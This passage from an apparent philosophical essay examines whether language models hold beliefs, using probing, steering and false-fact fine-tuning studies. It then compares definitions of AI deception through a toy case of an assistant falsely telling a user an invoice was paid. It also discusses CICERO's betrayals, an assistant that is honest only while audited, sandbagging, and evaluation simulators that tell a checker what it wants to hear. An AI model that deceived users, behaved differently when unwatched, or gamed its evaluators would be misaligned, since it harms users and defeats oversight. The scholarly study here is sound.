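*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) is a careful example of such evidence. The experimenters gave ordinary language models long sequences of symbols from a hidden Markov model, a process that emits symbols as it moves randomly between hidden states. Anyone who knows the rules of the process can use the symbols so far to calculate the probability of each hidden state. Specialists call this list of probabilities a "belief state". It can contain more information than is needed to predict the next symbol, because two hidden states may give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones.

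For each sequence, the experimenters fitted a linear probe to the activations at 1,000 positions and tested it on 4,000 others. The probes could recover the belief state. To check that they weren't just recovering the model's prediction of the next symbol, the experimenters compared them with probes for that prediction. In one process the belief state and the prediction are equivalent, and there, as expected, the activations showed no extra information beyond the prediction. Because the right answer is a calculated probability, this test is much cleaner than one that relies on facts such as those about Paris. However, "belief state" here means the probability that a perfect observer would assign, and finding it in the activations doesn't show what the model does with it.

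### Four standards

We can measure people's degrees of belief by paying them in a way that rewards honesty. Suppose Dana announces a probability x that a statement is true, and we pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² if it is false. If she is 70 per cent confident and says so, she expects 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51, or 79 cents. If she exaggerates and says 90 per cent, she expects 75 cents. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't collect the money and might not want it. They also thought that models did too little for their behaviour to reveal stable beliefs, which was truer of the chatbots of 2024 than of agents that carry out long tasks. Their other reason for looking inside models has held up better, which is that researchers can inspect every activation, change any of them, and start again with a model that remembers nothing.

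They propose four standards for calling an inner state belief-like, all of which come in degrees. The last column of the table includes some rivals they name and two invented ones, for uniformity and use.

| Standard | What it requires | How to test it | What else might pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | Compare them with settled facts | "True and easy to verify online" |
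| Coherence | The readings fit together, and rewording does not change them | Compare a statement with its negation, paraphrases and combinations | "Believed by most Westerners" |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works for all subjects | Train on cities, test on medicines | "The sentence is in English" |
| Use | The model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, to produce its output | Change the state and see what the model does | A switch for writing the word "true" |

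Accuracy is one of the criteria for belief because true beliefs are supposed to explain part of a model's success. Researchers can test it only on undisputed questions, which excludes free will, string theory and most of economics. On the remaining questions, the true answer is nearly always also the one that scientists accept and that one can look up.

Coherence is easier to test because it doesn't require knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's degrees of belief in "even" and "odd" should add up to one. However, too many things pass this test, since the statements that are true in some imagined world fit together as well as those that are true in ours.

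Researchers have tested whether models use their representations of truth by changing those representations. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked models whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, changed the activations from the pattern for true statements to the pattern for false ones, and checked whether the answer changed. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that this test is harder to apply to belief than to grammar. If we change the activations for "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" next instead of "are", but the expected effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to achieve. Accurate beliefs help both honest and deceptive models but lead to different replies.

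Of the four criteria, only the use criterion is clearly a clause in a structural definition, since it specifies what the state causes. Accuracy and coherence come from the behavioural tradition. They apply the principle of charity, which Davidson and Lewis applied to whole people, to the readings of one inner state. Someone could check a model's answers for accuracy and coherence without examining the network's internals, and if the readings always matched the answers, checking the readings too would add nothing. Accuracy is also a loose substitute for the structural clause that evidence causes the state, because a state could match the facts without responding to the evidence in front of the model.

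Neither definition includes uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic, and what counts as uniform depends on the techniques available. It partly serves the same purpose as the limits on mappings, because it stops a researcher from inventing a new way of reading the activations for every subject.

Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief don't mention desire. The everyday theory defines belief and desire together, so on that theory a system without goals has no beliefs. Their standards in effect define belief separately, so a state can be a belief even if nothing in the system is a desire. This leaves the use standard vague, because without goals we can't say what a belief ought to make the model do.

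### All four applied

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against the four standards. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the running total that each layer of the network reads and adds to. They also trained probes on the outputs of single attention heads, which carry information from one word to another.

Large models did well on accuracy. They also did well on use, since pushing their activations along the direction a probe had found (steering) reliably changed what they went on to do. Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

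This is a long way from probes that failed on "not", and it makes a flat denial harder to defend. The result for uniformity is weaker than it looks, though. Imagine a model that marks statements about cities on one coordinate, a, and statements about invoices on another, b. For a city, a is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, while b is 0. For an invoice it is the other way round. A probe trained on both subjects can simply add the two, since

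a + b > 0

exactly when the statement is true. It will work perfectly for both. Pushing the activations along this combined direction will also change the model's answers about both. So the model would pass on uniformity and on use although it has two separate states. An experimenter could find this out by changing a alone and asking about invoices.

The moderate score for coherence could be due to the probes or the models. Evidence from the models' answers suggests that it is at least partly due to the models. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) used multiple-choice questions in which any option was acceptable, to measure consistency separately from errors of reasoning. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, but the same models made more logical errors.

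Retractions give better evidence that a model uses what its activations encode than a switch from "True" to "False" does. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examined when a model takes back an answer it has just given. The model's activations marked the answers it stood by as correct and those it took back as incorrect, even where this did not match the facts. Steering towards "correct" suppressed retractions, and steering towards "incorrect" made them much more frequent. When steered towards "incorrect", a model would first generate more information to check its answer, such as a person's place of birth, instead of stopping after the name. Steering also changed how much the model attended to its own answer.

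Unlike a test of accuracy, this result shows that the state isn't merely a mark of truth, because the state correlates with the model's behaviour when the model is wrong. Its effects also look like those of doubt, which leads people to check before they take something back.

### Sixteen models, by probe and by answer

*Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) directly compares probes with answers in sixteen openly available models, all released in 2024 and with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters. It tests how easily a true statement stops counting as true. Its method, P-StaT, draws on the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's view that a rational believer's established beliefs survive small, justified changes in the evidence.

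The statements were about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Some were true, some were false, and two kinds were neither. One kind was about things in well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". The other used names that a program had made up, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", so the names could not have been in any model's training data.

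Dies and colleagues tested the probes by training a classifier to separate true statements from everything else, then retraining it with either the made-up statements or the fictional ones relabelled as true. They counted the true statements that the classifier accepted before retraining and rejected afterwards. As a control, they repeated the test with random numbers that imitated activations. They tested the answers by asking each model whether a statement was true, false or neither, and taking the most probable option. They then asked again with 100 made-up or fictional statements in front of the question. The table gives the share of all the true statements tested that the classifier or model accepted as true the first time but not the second.

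| | Probe, made-up | Probe, fictional | Probe, random numbers | Answer, made-up | Answer, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 36.3% | 26.1% |
| Medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Words | 32.7% | 4.1% | 2.6% | 21.4% | 18.4% |

In every row, the made-up statements disrupted both probes and answers more than the fictional ones did. Dies and colleagues conclude that familiarity determines how stable a model's truth judgements are. The models' activations fit this conclusion, since made-up statements lay close to true and false ones, while fictional statements usually formed a separate group.

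The two halves of the table measure different things, however. In the probe experiments, the model's activations stayed the same and only the classifier's labels changed. A large number in those columns means that true statements and made-up ones lie close together. In the answer experiments, the model received a different input. Connecting the two would require applying the original probe to the activations that the model produces after reading the 100 statements. If the probe still marked Surat as being in India while the answer changed, that would be a real disagreement between the model's inner state and its reply.

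The order of the rows also needs care, because a model can only withdraw a judgement it has already made. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that this affects the answers. Their counts imply that the models initially called 61 per cent of the true statements about cities true, and about 40 per cent of those about words. After the made-up statements, the models withdrew 59 per cent of these initial judgements for cities, 66 per cent for medicines and 53 per cent for words, so cities no longer come out worst.

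The results also depend on the probe. With a simpler probe, which draws a line from the average false statement to the average true one, fictional statements reduced stability the most, and statements about words were the most stable. Dies and colleagues attribute this to the simpler probe's sensitivity to averages. They may well be right, but it means that the claim "the representation is stable" is partly about the classifier.

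### Planting false facts

Most of these tests use facts that a model should know, which makes it hard to separate what the model believes from what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking instead whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its evidence, but decided that this was too hard to judge for a system that has read most of the internet. They noted, however, that whoever controls the training data could in principle deceive a model, as Descartes's demon would.

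Researchers now deliberately try to instill individual false beliefs in language models through synthetic document fine-tuning. One model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and scripts that treat a false statement as true, and researchers train a second model on them. If the second model comes to believe the statement, its answers about it should be false, and a good probe for belief should match those answers rather than the facts.

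Slocum and co-authors, in *Believe It or Not* (2025), studied how deeply models hold facts planted in this way, and which documents plant them best. They started with poor documents, which contradicted the invented background, mentioned the false fact only vaguely, and contained obvious signs of being artificial, such as the placeholder "[Name Here]". They then had Claude revise the documents, focusing on different features. Consistency with the background and direct support for the fact mattered more than realism. The apparent credibility of the source made little difference. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened belief somewhat, mainly in a test that presented the model with a highly technical description.

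This bears on the platitude that evidence causes belief. It evidently does in these models, but they seem less sensitive to sources than a person, who would trust a medical journal more than a form letter with the name left blank. It is fairer to attribute this difference to training being unlike reading than to count it against calling the result belief. Training adjusts the network to predict each document, whoever is supposed to have written it, so the insensitivity may come from the procedure rather than from how the model weighs what it reads afterwards.

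Depth also depends on which other beliefs change. If Dana learns that a supplier has gone bankrupt, she should revise her view of its next delivery and keep her view of the rent. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports a small experiment that used probes to measure "belief probabilities" before and after the training. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the planted fact shifted related beliefs in the expected direction, but it also shifted unrelated ones. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, unrelated beliefs mostly stayed the same, but related ones did not always change. Belief requires that related beliefs change and unrelated ones stay the same, and neither model reliably met both conditions.

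Researchers can also supply the false fact in the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, always with the fact in a marked section at the start, so that the model would learn to treat whatever appeared there as true. For comparison, it trained 25 other models in the usual way, each on 10,000 documents about one fact. The marked section worked better than telling the original model the fact. But when someone argued back over several turns, the model abandoned the fact more easily than the models that had the fact trained into them.

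Two models may give the same false answer when first asked, yet one may hold to it more firmly than the other. Detecting this difference requires either further questions or an examination of where each model stores the information.

### What a log of thoughts would need

Chalmers distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which a person has even when asleep, from occurrent beliefs, or judgements, which are active at the moment. In a network, dispositional beliefs would be encoded in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations. A fact trained into a model can be a dispositional belief, but a fact given only in the prompt lasts as long as the conversation.

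He uses the name "propositional interpretability" for explaining an AI system by its attitudes to propositions. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, since "invoice", "Dana" and "paid" could be active in an assistant that wants her to pay the invoice and in one that thinks she has already done so. The long-term aim is what he calls thought logging. A logging system would take the facts about a network's computations, together with relevant facts about its surroundings, and print a running list of its attitudes. For Dana's assistant, with invented numbers, the list might look like one of these:

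| | Mistaken assistant | Hostile assistant |
|---|---|---|
| After opening the record | Judges (0.9): the invoice was paid | Judges (0.9): the invoice is unpaid |
| When Dana asks | Goal: Dana has a true answer | Goal: Dana has a false answer |
| Action | Writes "The invoice was paid" | Writes "The invoice was paid" |

Nobody can currently produce such a list, and Chalmers describes what each current method lacks. A complete log would be infinite, because anyone who believes p also believes "p or q" for every q. So the system would have to record only active judgements, or answer queries instead.

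A method for finding beliefs would also have to detect thoughts that nobody had anticipated. An ordinary probe tests for one proposition that the researcher chose beforehand. In 2024 Jiahai Feng and colleagues overcame this limit on a small scale by combining a probe for names, a probe for countries and a third that detected which name went with which country. Together, these could identify "Greg lives in Italy" without a probe for that sentence.

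Sparse auto-encoders are more open-ended. They learn to rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. The largest one that Anthropic applied to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had 34 million features, with around 100 active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable when Claude itself interpreted them. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But most of these features resemble concepts, and researchers can't tell from a list of active concepts how they combine into propositions, or which attitude the model takes to those propositions.

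The largest gap concerns attitudes other than belief. Researchers can train a probe for truth on statements they know to be true or false, but to train one for goals, they would need cases in which they already knew the model's goals. Models that reason in words before answering seem to produce a log of their own attitudes, including goals, but Chalmers notes that such reasoning is often unfaithful to the model's internal processes and leaves much of them out.

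A fuller log would add the reasons for each attitude. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) study such reasons through behaviour. They had models choose between two profiles that varied on several graded attributes, and compared the attribute a model said had mattered most with the one inferred from its choices. Where the two differ, a log copied from the model's own account would be wrong.

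Even if we could read the network perfectly, we would still need a theory to determine which patterns are attitudes and which propositions they are about. Chalmers thinks partial theories of this kind are probably possible, and that AI systems are a good place to test them.

### Borrowing a role from cognitive science

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes the human mind as many specialised processes running in parallel and a workspace with limited capacity that makes a few selected contents available to all of them. On this theory, those contents are the ones a person can report and put to new uses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) argues that language models also have a global workspace, formed by the representations they can put into words.

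This is Lewis's method with a scientific theory in place of the platitudes. To show that some activations have the role of a workspace, researchers would need to show that changing one of them affects many unrelated tasks at once, while changing a representation outside the workspace affects only a few. Showing that the model can put the activations into words wouldn't be enough.

The contents of a global workspace are not the same as a person's beliefs. At any moment, the workspace holds almost none of what the person believes, and it may also hold hopes and suppositions. A global workspace in a language model would be a good place to look for active judgements, but we would still need a way to distinguish them from its other contents.

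### When the probe and the answer disagree

Suppose a probe indicates "unpaid" while the assistant writes "The invoice was paid". If an engineer shifts the pattern that the probe detects and nothing else changes, the disagreement is no evidence of what the assistant believes.

If the list of outstanding bills, the forecast and the response to "Settle every open account" all change with the pattern, it has most of the functions of a belief, and one false reply is not enough to disqualify it. We can then say that the assistant believes the invoice is unpaid and wrote something else. Why it did so is a separate question about its goals. But if the pattern affects only the forecast, and another pattern governs the payments and the reply, each state has only some of the functions of a belief. Describing both would then be more informative than calling one of them the belief.

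Someone who defines belief by behaviour can also say that the reply did not match the assistant's belief, as long as the probe's reading is a good predictor of what the assistant does on other occasions. None of these experiments has produced a case where the two definitions would clearly lead to different conclusions.

P-StaT can't establish that the probe detects beliefs the models' answers miss, either. Before any relabelling, the probe accepted 94 per cent of the true statements about cities, while the models accepted 61 per cent. Hidden belief might explain that gap, but so might differences in training. The models had to answer by choosing a letter, which may have been unfamiliar because seven of the sixteen had no training as chat assistants, while the probe had thousands of labelled examples to learn from.

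The view that large models have several belief-like states, some perhaps shared across many subjects, best fits the evidence. The view that they have none now looks the least likely, at least by the four standards, because Mendozza and Søgaard's steering experiments and the experiments on retracted answers both found states that encode a judgement of whether a statement is true and affect what the model does next. A single state for every subject remains possible, but a direction that works across subjects could be the sum of several. Marks and Tegmark found different directions even for positive and negated sentences about cities, and facts in the prompt are easier to override than facts in the weights.

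That would be awkward for a definition on which "belief" must name one state, as Lewis suggested it might, but less so for a weighted list of conditions, which several states can meet to different degrees. Dana's engineer could then check the state that governs payments separately from the state that governs replies, and repair whichever is wrong.

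## Deception as a test of the two kinds of definition

Even if the engineer found out what the assistant believed about the invoice, she would not yet know whether it had deceived Dana. The traditional definition of deception, intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false, contains three mental terms:

- Dana *believes* that the invoice was paid.
- The assistant *knows or believes* that it was not.
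- The assistant *intends* Dana to believe that it was.

The last is the most demanding because it is a mental state about another mental state. An assistant could have beliefs about invoices and goals about payments without any attitude toward what Dana believes.

Nobody doubts that Dana has beliefs. Researchers have tried three approaches to the two terms that apply to the assistant: defining them by behaviour, doing without them, and replacing them with terms for less demanding inner states.

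### A game about an invoice

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) defines belief and intention by what agents do and what they would do in other circumstances. A structural causal game is a diagram of the environment, the agents' decisions and their payoffs, with arrows showing what influences what. Each agent chooses a policy, a rule for what to do given what it observes, to maximise its expected payoff. Because the arrows represent causes, we can change one part of the game and work out what the agents would do instead.

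Their main example is a war game in which a weak army acts like a strong one to avoid an attack. We can use the same numbers in a game about Dana's invoice. The record lists the invoice as paid with probability 0.9. The assistant sees the record and writes "paid" or "unpaid". Dana sees only the reply, then decides whether to send money. She gets 1 point for paying an unpaid invoice or leaving a paid one alone, and 0 otherwise. The assistant gets 2 points if she sends no money, and 1 point if its reply is true.

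Suppose Dana sends money if and only if the assistant writes "unpaid".

| Record | Reply | Dana | Assistant's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | "Paid" | Sends nothing | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Paid | "Unpaid" | Sends money | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Unpaid | "Paid" | Sends nothing | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Unpaid | "Unpaid" | Sends money | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The assistant always writes "paid", because it does better that way whatever the record lists. Dana cannot improve on her policy either, because she reads "paid" every time, and leaving the bill alone earns her 0.9 points on average, compared with 0.1 for paying it.

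Ward and colleagues say that an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knows the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. Philosophers call acting as though one knows something *acceptance*, and many distinguish it from belief, but this definition treats the two as the same. For example, a barrister may accept during a trial that her client is innocent without believing it.

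To find out what Dana believes, we imagine a second game in which she knows whether the invoice was paid. In that game she would send money only if it was unpaid. In the original game she never sends money, which is how she would act if she knew the invoice was paid, but not if she knew it was unpaid. So she believes it was paid, and when the record lists it as unpaid, her belief is false.

An agent intends to influence something if it made its decision for the sake of that influence, and would have decided differently if the effect were already guaranteed. Suppose the bank has frozen Dana's account, so no money can go out whatever the assistant writes. The assistant gets its 2 points either way, and if the invoice is unpaid, it can earn a third by saying so. It would therefore tell the truth, which shows that in the original game it wrote "paid" to stop the payment.

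On this account, the assistant deceives Dana about a proposition if it intends to bring about her decision, she falsely believes the proposition, and the assistant does not believe it. As shown above, the first two conditions hold when the invoice is unpaid. The third also holds, because the assistant writes "paid" even when it can see that the invoice is unpaid.

The definition also correctly excludes honest failures. Ward and colleagues describe a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99 per cent accurate, and who occasionally makes a wrong call that he believes. Likewise, an assistant that misread the record would have written "unpaid" if it had known better, so it believes its own reply and does not deceive Dana. In another example, a submarine signals the true location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message. Similarly, an assistant that writes "unpaid" on a faulty screen that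 drops the first two letters causes a false belief without intending to.

So a behavioural definition can distinguish error from deceit. But it did so here only because we wrote the assistant's payoffs into the game. Without them, we could not have worked out what the assistant would do if the account were frozen. With a real assistant, we would have to infer what it wants from what it does, and different combinations of belief and desire can produce the same behaviour. We could tell it that the account was frozen and see whether its reply changed, but this test would work only if it believed us.

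### No belief about the record in front of it

The assistant in the game does not believe that the invoice was paid. To believe that it is unpaid, the assistant would have to act differently if it knew the invoice had been paid, but it writes "paid" then too. By this definition, the assistant has no belief either way, even though it can see the record.

Ward and colleagues require behaviour to respond to a fact because an observer could not otherwise infer the belief from the behaviour. They acknowledge that beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behaviour.

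Their definition of deception still works in this case because it is weaker than the traditional one. They follow the philosopher Thomas Carson, who requires only that the deceiver *not believe* the statement is true. Suppose the assistant is bluffing. It hasn't opened the record, and it writes "paid" so that Dana will leave the bill alone. If the payment had already been blocked, it would have admitted that it hadn't checked. If the invoice is unpaid, this is deception on Carson's definition but not on the traditional one, which requires the assistant to believe that its reply is false.

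It seems reasonable to call the bluff deception. However, under the acceptance test, neither an assistant that never looked at the record nor one that read it and wrote the opposite has a belief about the invoice. An engineer could stop the bluff by making the assistant check its records, but this would not stop an assistant that already reads the record and writes the opposite.

She might find the missing belief in another decision. If the assistant also prepares a cash forecast and includes the invoice whenever the record lists it as unpaid, the forecast does depend on the record. An interpretivist, who considers all of a system's behaviour together, would probably say that the assistant believes the invoice is unpaid and is lying to Dana. The difficulty therefore comes from inferring a belief from a single decision, which a behavioural definition does not have to do.

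### Leaving out the deceiver's mind

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others, as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. They look for a regular pattern in which other people's false beliefs promote an outcome connected with an AI system's training or functioning. They do not strictly require the system to have a goal of producing false beliefs, and they leave open whether it has any beliefs or goals at all.

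One example from Park and colleagues is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England against any such invasion. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. The researchers think there are good arguments that some AI systems have beliefs and goals, but they do not want the response to AI deception to wait until philosophers agree.

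This definition makes sense for a regulator, since customers who wrongly think they have paid their bills will incur the same late fees whatever happened inside the assistant. It is less helpful to an engineer. Suppose training rewarded the assistant whenever users seemed satisfied, and it learned to write "The invoice was paid" without opening the record. The definition counts both this habit and a plan to mislead Dana as deception, although the two need different repairs.

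It is also hard to say what makes a false belief a *means* if the system has no goals. We would have to look at its training to see whether the false replies persisted because of what the false beliefs achieved. If replies based on misread records pleased users, training might have reinforced the misreading too, and it would be unclear whether to call the result error or deception.

### Generalised beliefs and desires

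In the 2026 draft *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann argues that behavioural definitions do not consistently separate deception from error. One definition he criticises is Christian Tarsney's, under which a statement is deceptive if it tends to move people away from what they would believe with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Thormann imagines a language model that learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists. There isn't one, but the model represents the claim as true, tells a user so, and links to a forum post as evidence. By Tarsney's definition the statement is deceptive, although the model only repeated what it had learned.

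Thormann calls a definition of deception "behavioural" if it does not refer to any belief-like or desire-like states of the deceiver. His example is therefore no objection to Ward and colleagues' definition, which refers to such states and defines them by behaviour. Under their definition, if the model would have answered differently had it known that the emoji did not exist, it believed its answer and did not deceive anyone.

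He also argues that skilled deception may look exactly like honesty from the outside. An assistant might report every invoice correctly while auditors are watching and lie about one supplier when they are not. Auditors could not tell it from an honest assistant, but a definition based on dispositions would still separate the two, because they are disposed to act differently when unwatched. The objection is stronger against relying on behavioural tests than against behavioural definitions. It does count against the definitions when a hostile assistant and a mistaken one would give the same reply to every input.

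His remaining complaint is that behavioural definitions give little guidance to researchers looking for signs of deception inside a network. Tarsney's definition describes an effect on listeners, so it does not specify what to train a probe to detect.

Thormann replaces belief and desire with two less demanding states, which he calls g-beliefs and g-desires ("g" for "generalised"). He defines them together:

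1. A g-belief that p and a g-desire that q function together to cause behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is the case.
2. The two can vary separately. Combining the same desire with some other belief, or the same belief with some other desire, leads to different behaviour.

"Function" here means that the states exist because a designer intended them to have this role or because training selected them for it. A g-belief can therefore be false, just as a heart valve can be faulty. A thermostat qualifies because it combines a measured temperature with an adjustable target. An animal's alarm call that always triggers flight does not qualify, because it does not separate the information that a predator is near from the urge to run.

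This is a structural definition in Lewis's style, with a much shorter theory. It can also find a belief where the acceptance test found none:

| The assistant g-believes that the invoice | It g-desires that Dana | It writes |
|---|---|---|
| Was paid | Has a true answer | "Paid" |
| Is unpaid | Has a true answer | "Unpaid" |
| Was paid | Thinks it was paid | "Paid" |
| Is unpaid | Thinks it was paid | "Paid" |

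If an assistant always wants Dana to think that the invoice was paid, we observe only the last two rows, where the reply doesn't depend on the record. But suppose the assistant also has a state that would produce the first two rows if combined with a different desire, and that training selected the state for this role. Then the assistant g-believes that the invoice is unpaid even while it writes "paid".

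On Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives someone if it meets two conditions. It must cause her to believe a false claim that it g-believes is false, and its behaviour must result from a g-desire that she believe the claim and a g-belief that the behaviour will make her believe it. The second condition excludes the three-cell spreadsheet that satisfied our small theory of belief, because no cell in it represents the effect of its display on Dana.

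### Five assistants and four definitions

The table applies the definitions to five assistants. Each assistant writes "paid" when the invoice is unpaid, and Dana believes it. The column for systematic false belief assumes that the assistant does this regularly.

| Assistant | Traditional | Acceptance | Systematic false belief | Generalised attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the record and wants to inform Dana | No | No | No | No |
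| Reads it correctly and wants Dana to think the bill was paid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hasn't opened it and wants Dana to think the bill was paid | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reads it correctly and wants to stop the payment, with no attitude to what Dana believes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Writes "paid" from a habit that training instilled because it stopped payments | No | Unclear | Yes | No |

The fourth row has "yes" in the acceptance column because the assistant only has to intend Dana's decision, not her belief. In the last row, the result depends on what "would have decided differently" means for a trained system. If we freeze Dana's account without changing the network, the network still writes "paid" from habit, so it did not intend to stop the payment. But if we retrained it with the account frozen, it might never acquire the habit.

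Thormann modelled his definition on the traditional one, so the two agree in every row. They differ in how easily a machine can meet their conditions. Someone who denies that language models have beliefs can still accept that they have g-beliefs, since even thermostats do.

A drawback of his definition is that we cannot establish a g-belief by examining the network alone, because we also need to know why training produced the state. But this requirement helps to exclude contrived ways of dividing up a network. For example, it rules out a trace of the word "unpaid" that never affects anything, since usefulness for guiding replies cannot explain why that trace is there.

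It also gives researchers a state to look for, one that represents how the system's own words affect what someone believes. Thormann suggests training a probe on stories in which a character acquires a true or false belief, then checking whether the same pattern is active at the end of a model's deceptive answer. If disrupting the pattern made the model worse at deceiving, this would be evidence that the pattern has the right role.

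Existing experiments fall short of this. In 2024 Wannan Yang and colleagues told models to answer honestly or lie about true and false statements. When models that could lie were told to do so, the activation patterns for true and false statements swapped in their last layers. Replacing those activations with ones from the honest condition made the answers honest. This suggests that the models have separate states for the facts and for the instruction, but it does not show that they represented what their listener would come to believe.

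Smith and colleagues describe how a chess program may regularly play a certain kind of attack without any component that represents it, because it chooses each move by a fresh search. An assistant that misled people just as flexibly, without any state that represented their beliefs, would divide the two kinds of definition more sharply. It would be a deceiver under a dispositional definition but not under Thormann's, at least in the version that requires inner states. Thormann thinks such a system is unlikely, because information about the listener has to pass through something inside the system to reach the reply. Smith and colleagues do not find the chess mechanism very plausible for language models either.

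### Labelling cases for a detector

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack agreed cases for testing a deception detector partly because very different processes can produce the same false signal. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. The most worrying risks from AI resemble the poker player's bluff.

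They suggest changing what the audience believes to tell habit from strategy. A dog may have learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without knowing that its owner thinks it needs the toilet. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. To test the assistant, Dana could say she has just read the record herself. An assistant that tracks her beliefs should then try something other than "paid", since that will no longer convince her.

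Two of their case studies, with models from 2025, show how labels can go wrong. In the first, from an honesty test called MASK, the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. After an incident that nobody else knows about, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was. Under the test's rules, this answer is dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the instructions. But Gemini also described its rigid posture and unwavering gaze, as if it were writing a story. When the experimenters asked who would be most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, Gemini very often named AI safety researchers or engineers, but it rarely did so for prompts from real users.

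In the second case, the instructions told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Smith and colleagues conclude that this probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case it was being honest when it claimed to be Qwen. One could label the claim a lie, since the model says it is Gemini without the instructions, but it was very hard to get it to drop the claim. In MASK, by contrast, the message "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always ended its performances. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same lasting effect as the instructions.

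Under any of our definitions, we need more evidence to decide whether these labels are correct. The secret agent deceives nobody if the only real reader knows that the scene is fiction, but we also need to know whether the model treated it as fiction. Gemini's persistence in the second case is consistent with either a changed belief or a determined lie. Smith and colleagues note that questioning a model is a good way to find out what it believes unless it is keeping up a lie, which is the possibility we need to test here.

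Researchers could instead use only cases in which a model writes out a plan to deceive before answering. This gives clear labels for many current models, but a detector that passed such a test might only be recognising written plans, and it could miss a model that deceived without writing one. Researchers could also study agents, because they can compare what an agent says with what it does. If a system that only talks contradicts itself, we may not know which statement it believes.

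Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to avoid unwarranted mentalistic language, and to separate a system's ability to do something from its tendency to do it uninstructed. In one study they review, researchers told a model to answer wrongly if the right answer might provide dangerous information, and then described it as strategically underperforming. Saying that the model followed an instruction to answer wrongly would fit the same result and be a weaker claim. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously. But their advice is hard to follow completely, since they themselves describe deception as an attempt to mislead another agent with untrue information, and "attempt" is also a mental term.

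### Honest answers and answers that satisfy a checker

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which Ward co-wrote in June 2026, is about training systems to be honest. It calls an answer truthful if the answer is correct, and honest if the answer is what the system considers most probable. If a football referee wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes and so overrules a correct flag, his call is honest but not truthful.

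Suppose developers train the assistant to answer questions about invoices, and a bookkeeper rewards each answer that agrees with her own best guess. The assistant could learn to report either what it believes about the invoice or what the bookkeeper would conclude. In the second case, it is an "evaluation simulator". The paper proves two results about these two possibilities.

- If the bookkeeper makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. For example, she might take a certain stamp as proof of payment when it only means that the invoice arrived.
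- If she makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, say with forged receipts, then training *may* produce an evaluation simulator. This holds for any training strategy that is indifferent between agents that perform perfectly in training.

The second result holds because both ways of answering earn every available reward during training, so the rewards do not favour the honest one. The theorem does not establish how often training would produce a simulator, and real training methods may favour one kind of agent, perhaps because it is easier to learn.

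Both results assume that the developers can reward only what they can observe, and that they and the agent describe the world with the same variables. They also assume that the agent makes no mistakes about what it directly observes and that every question clearly refers to one variable. "Robustly capable" means that the agent chooses the best policy however circumstances change, which no existing system does. The first result also requires, among other conditions, that the answer affects the payoff only directly. Our invoice game breaks that condition, because the assistant's points depend on what Dana does after reading the reply.

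The result does not refute behavioural definitions of honesty, because an honest assistant and a simulator have different dispositions. If each were shown a receipt it recognised as forged, the assistant would say "unpaid" and the simulator would say "paid". The theorem limits how much developers can achieve by rewarding behaviour in a restricted range of cases. This is a reason to look for evidence inside the network, which the paper proposes using in training. A simulator is also not necessarily a deceiver in Thormann's sense, since it may write something it g-believes to be false without any desire about what Dana believes.

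### GPT-6.1 Astra

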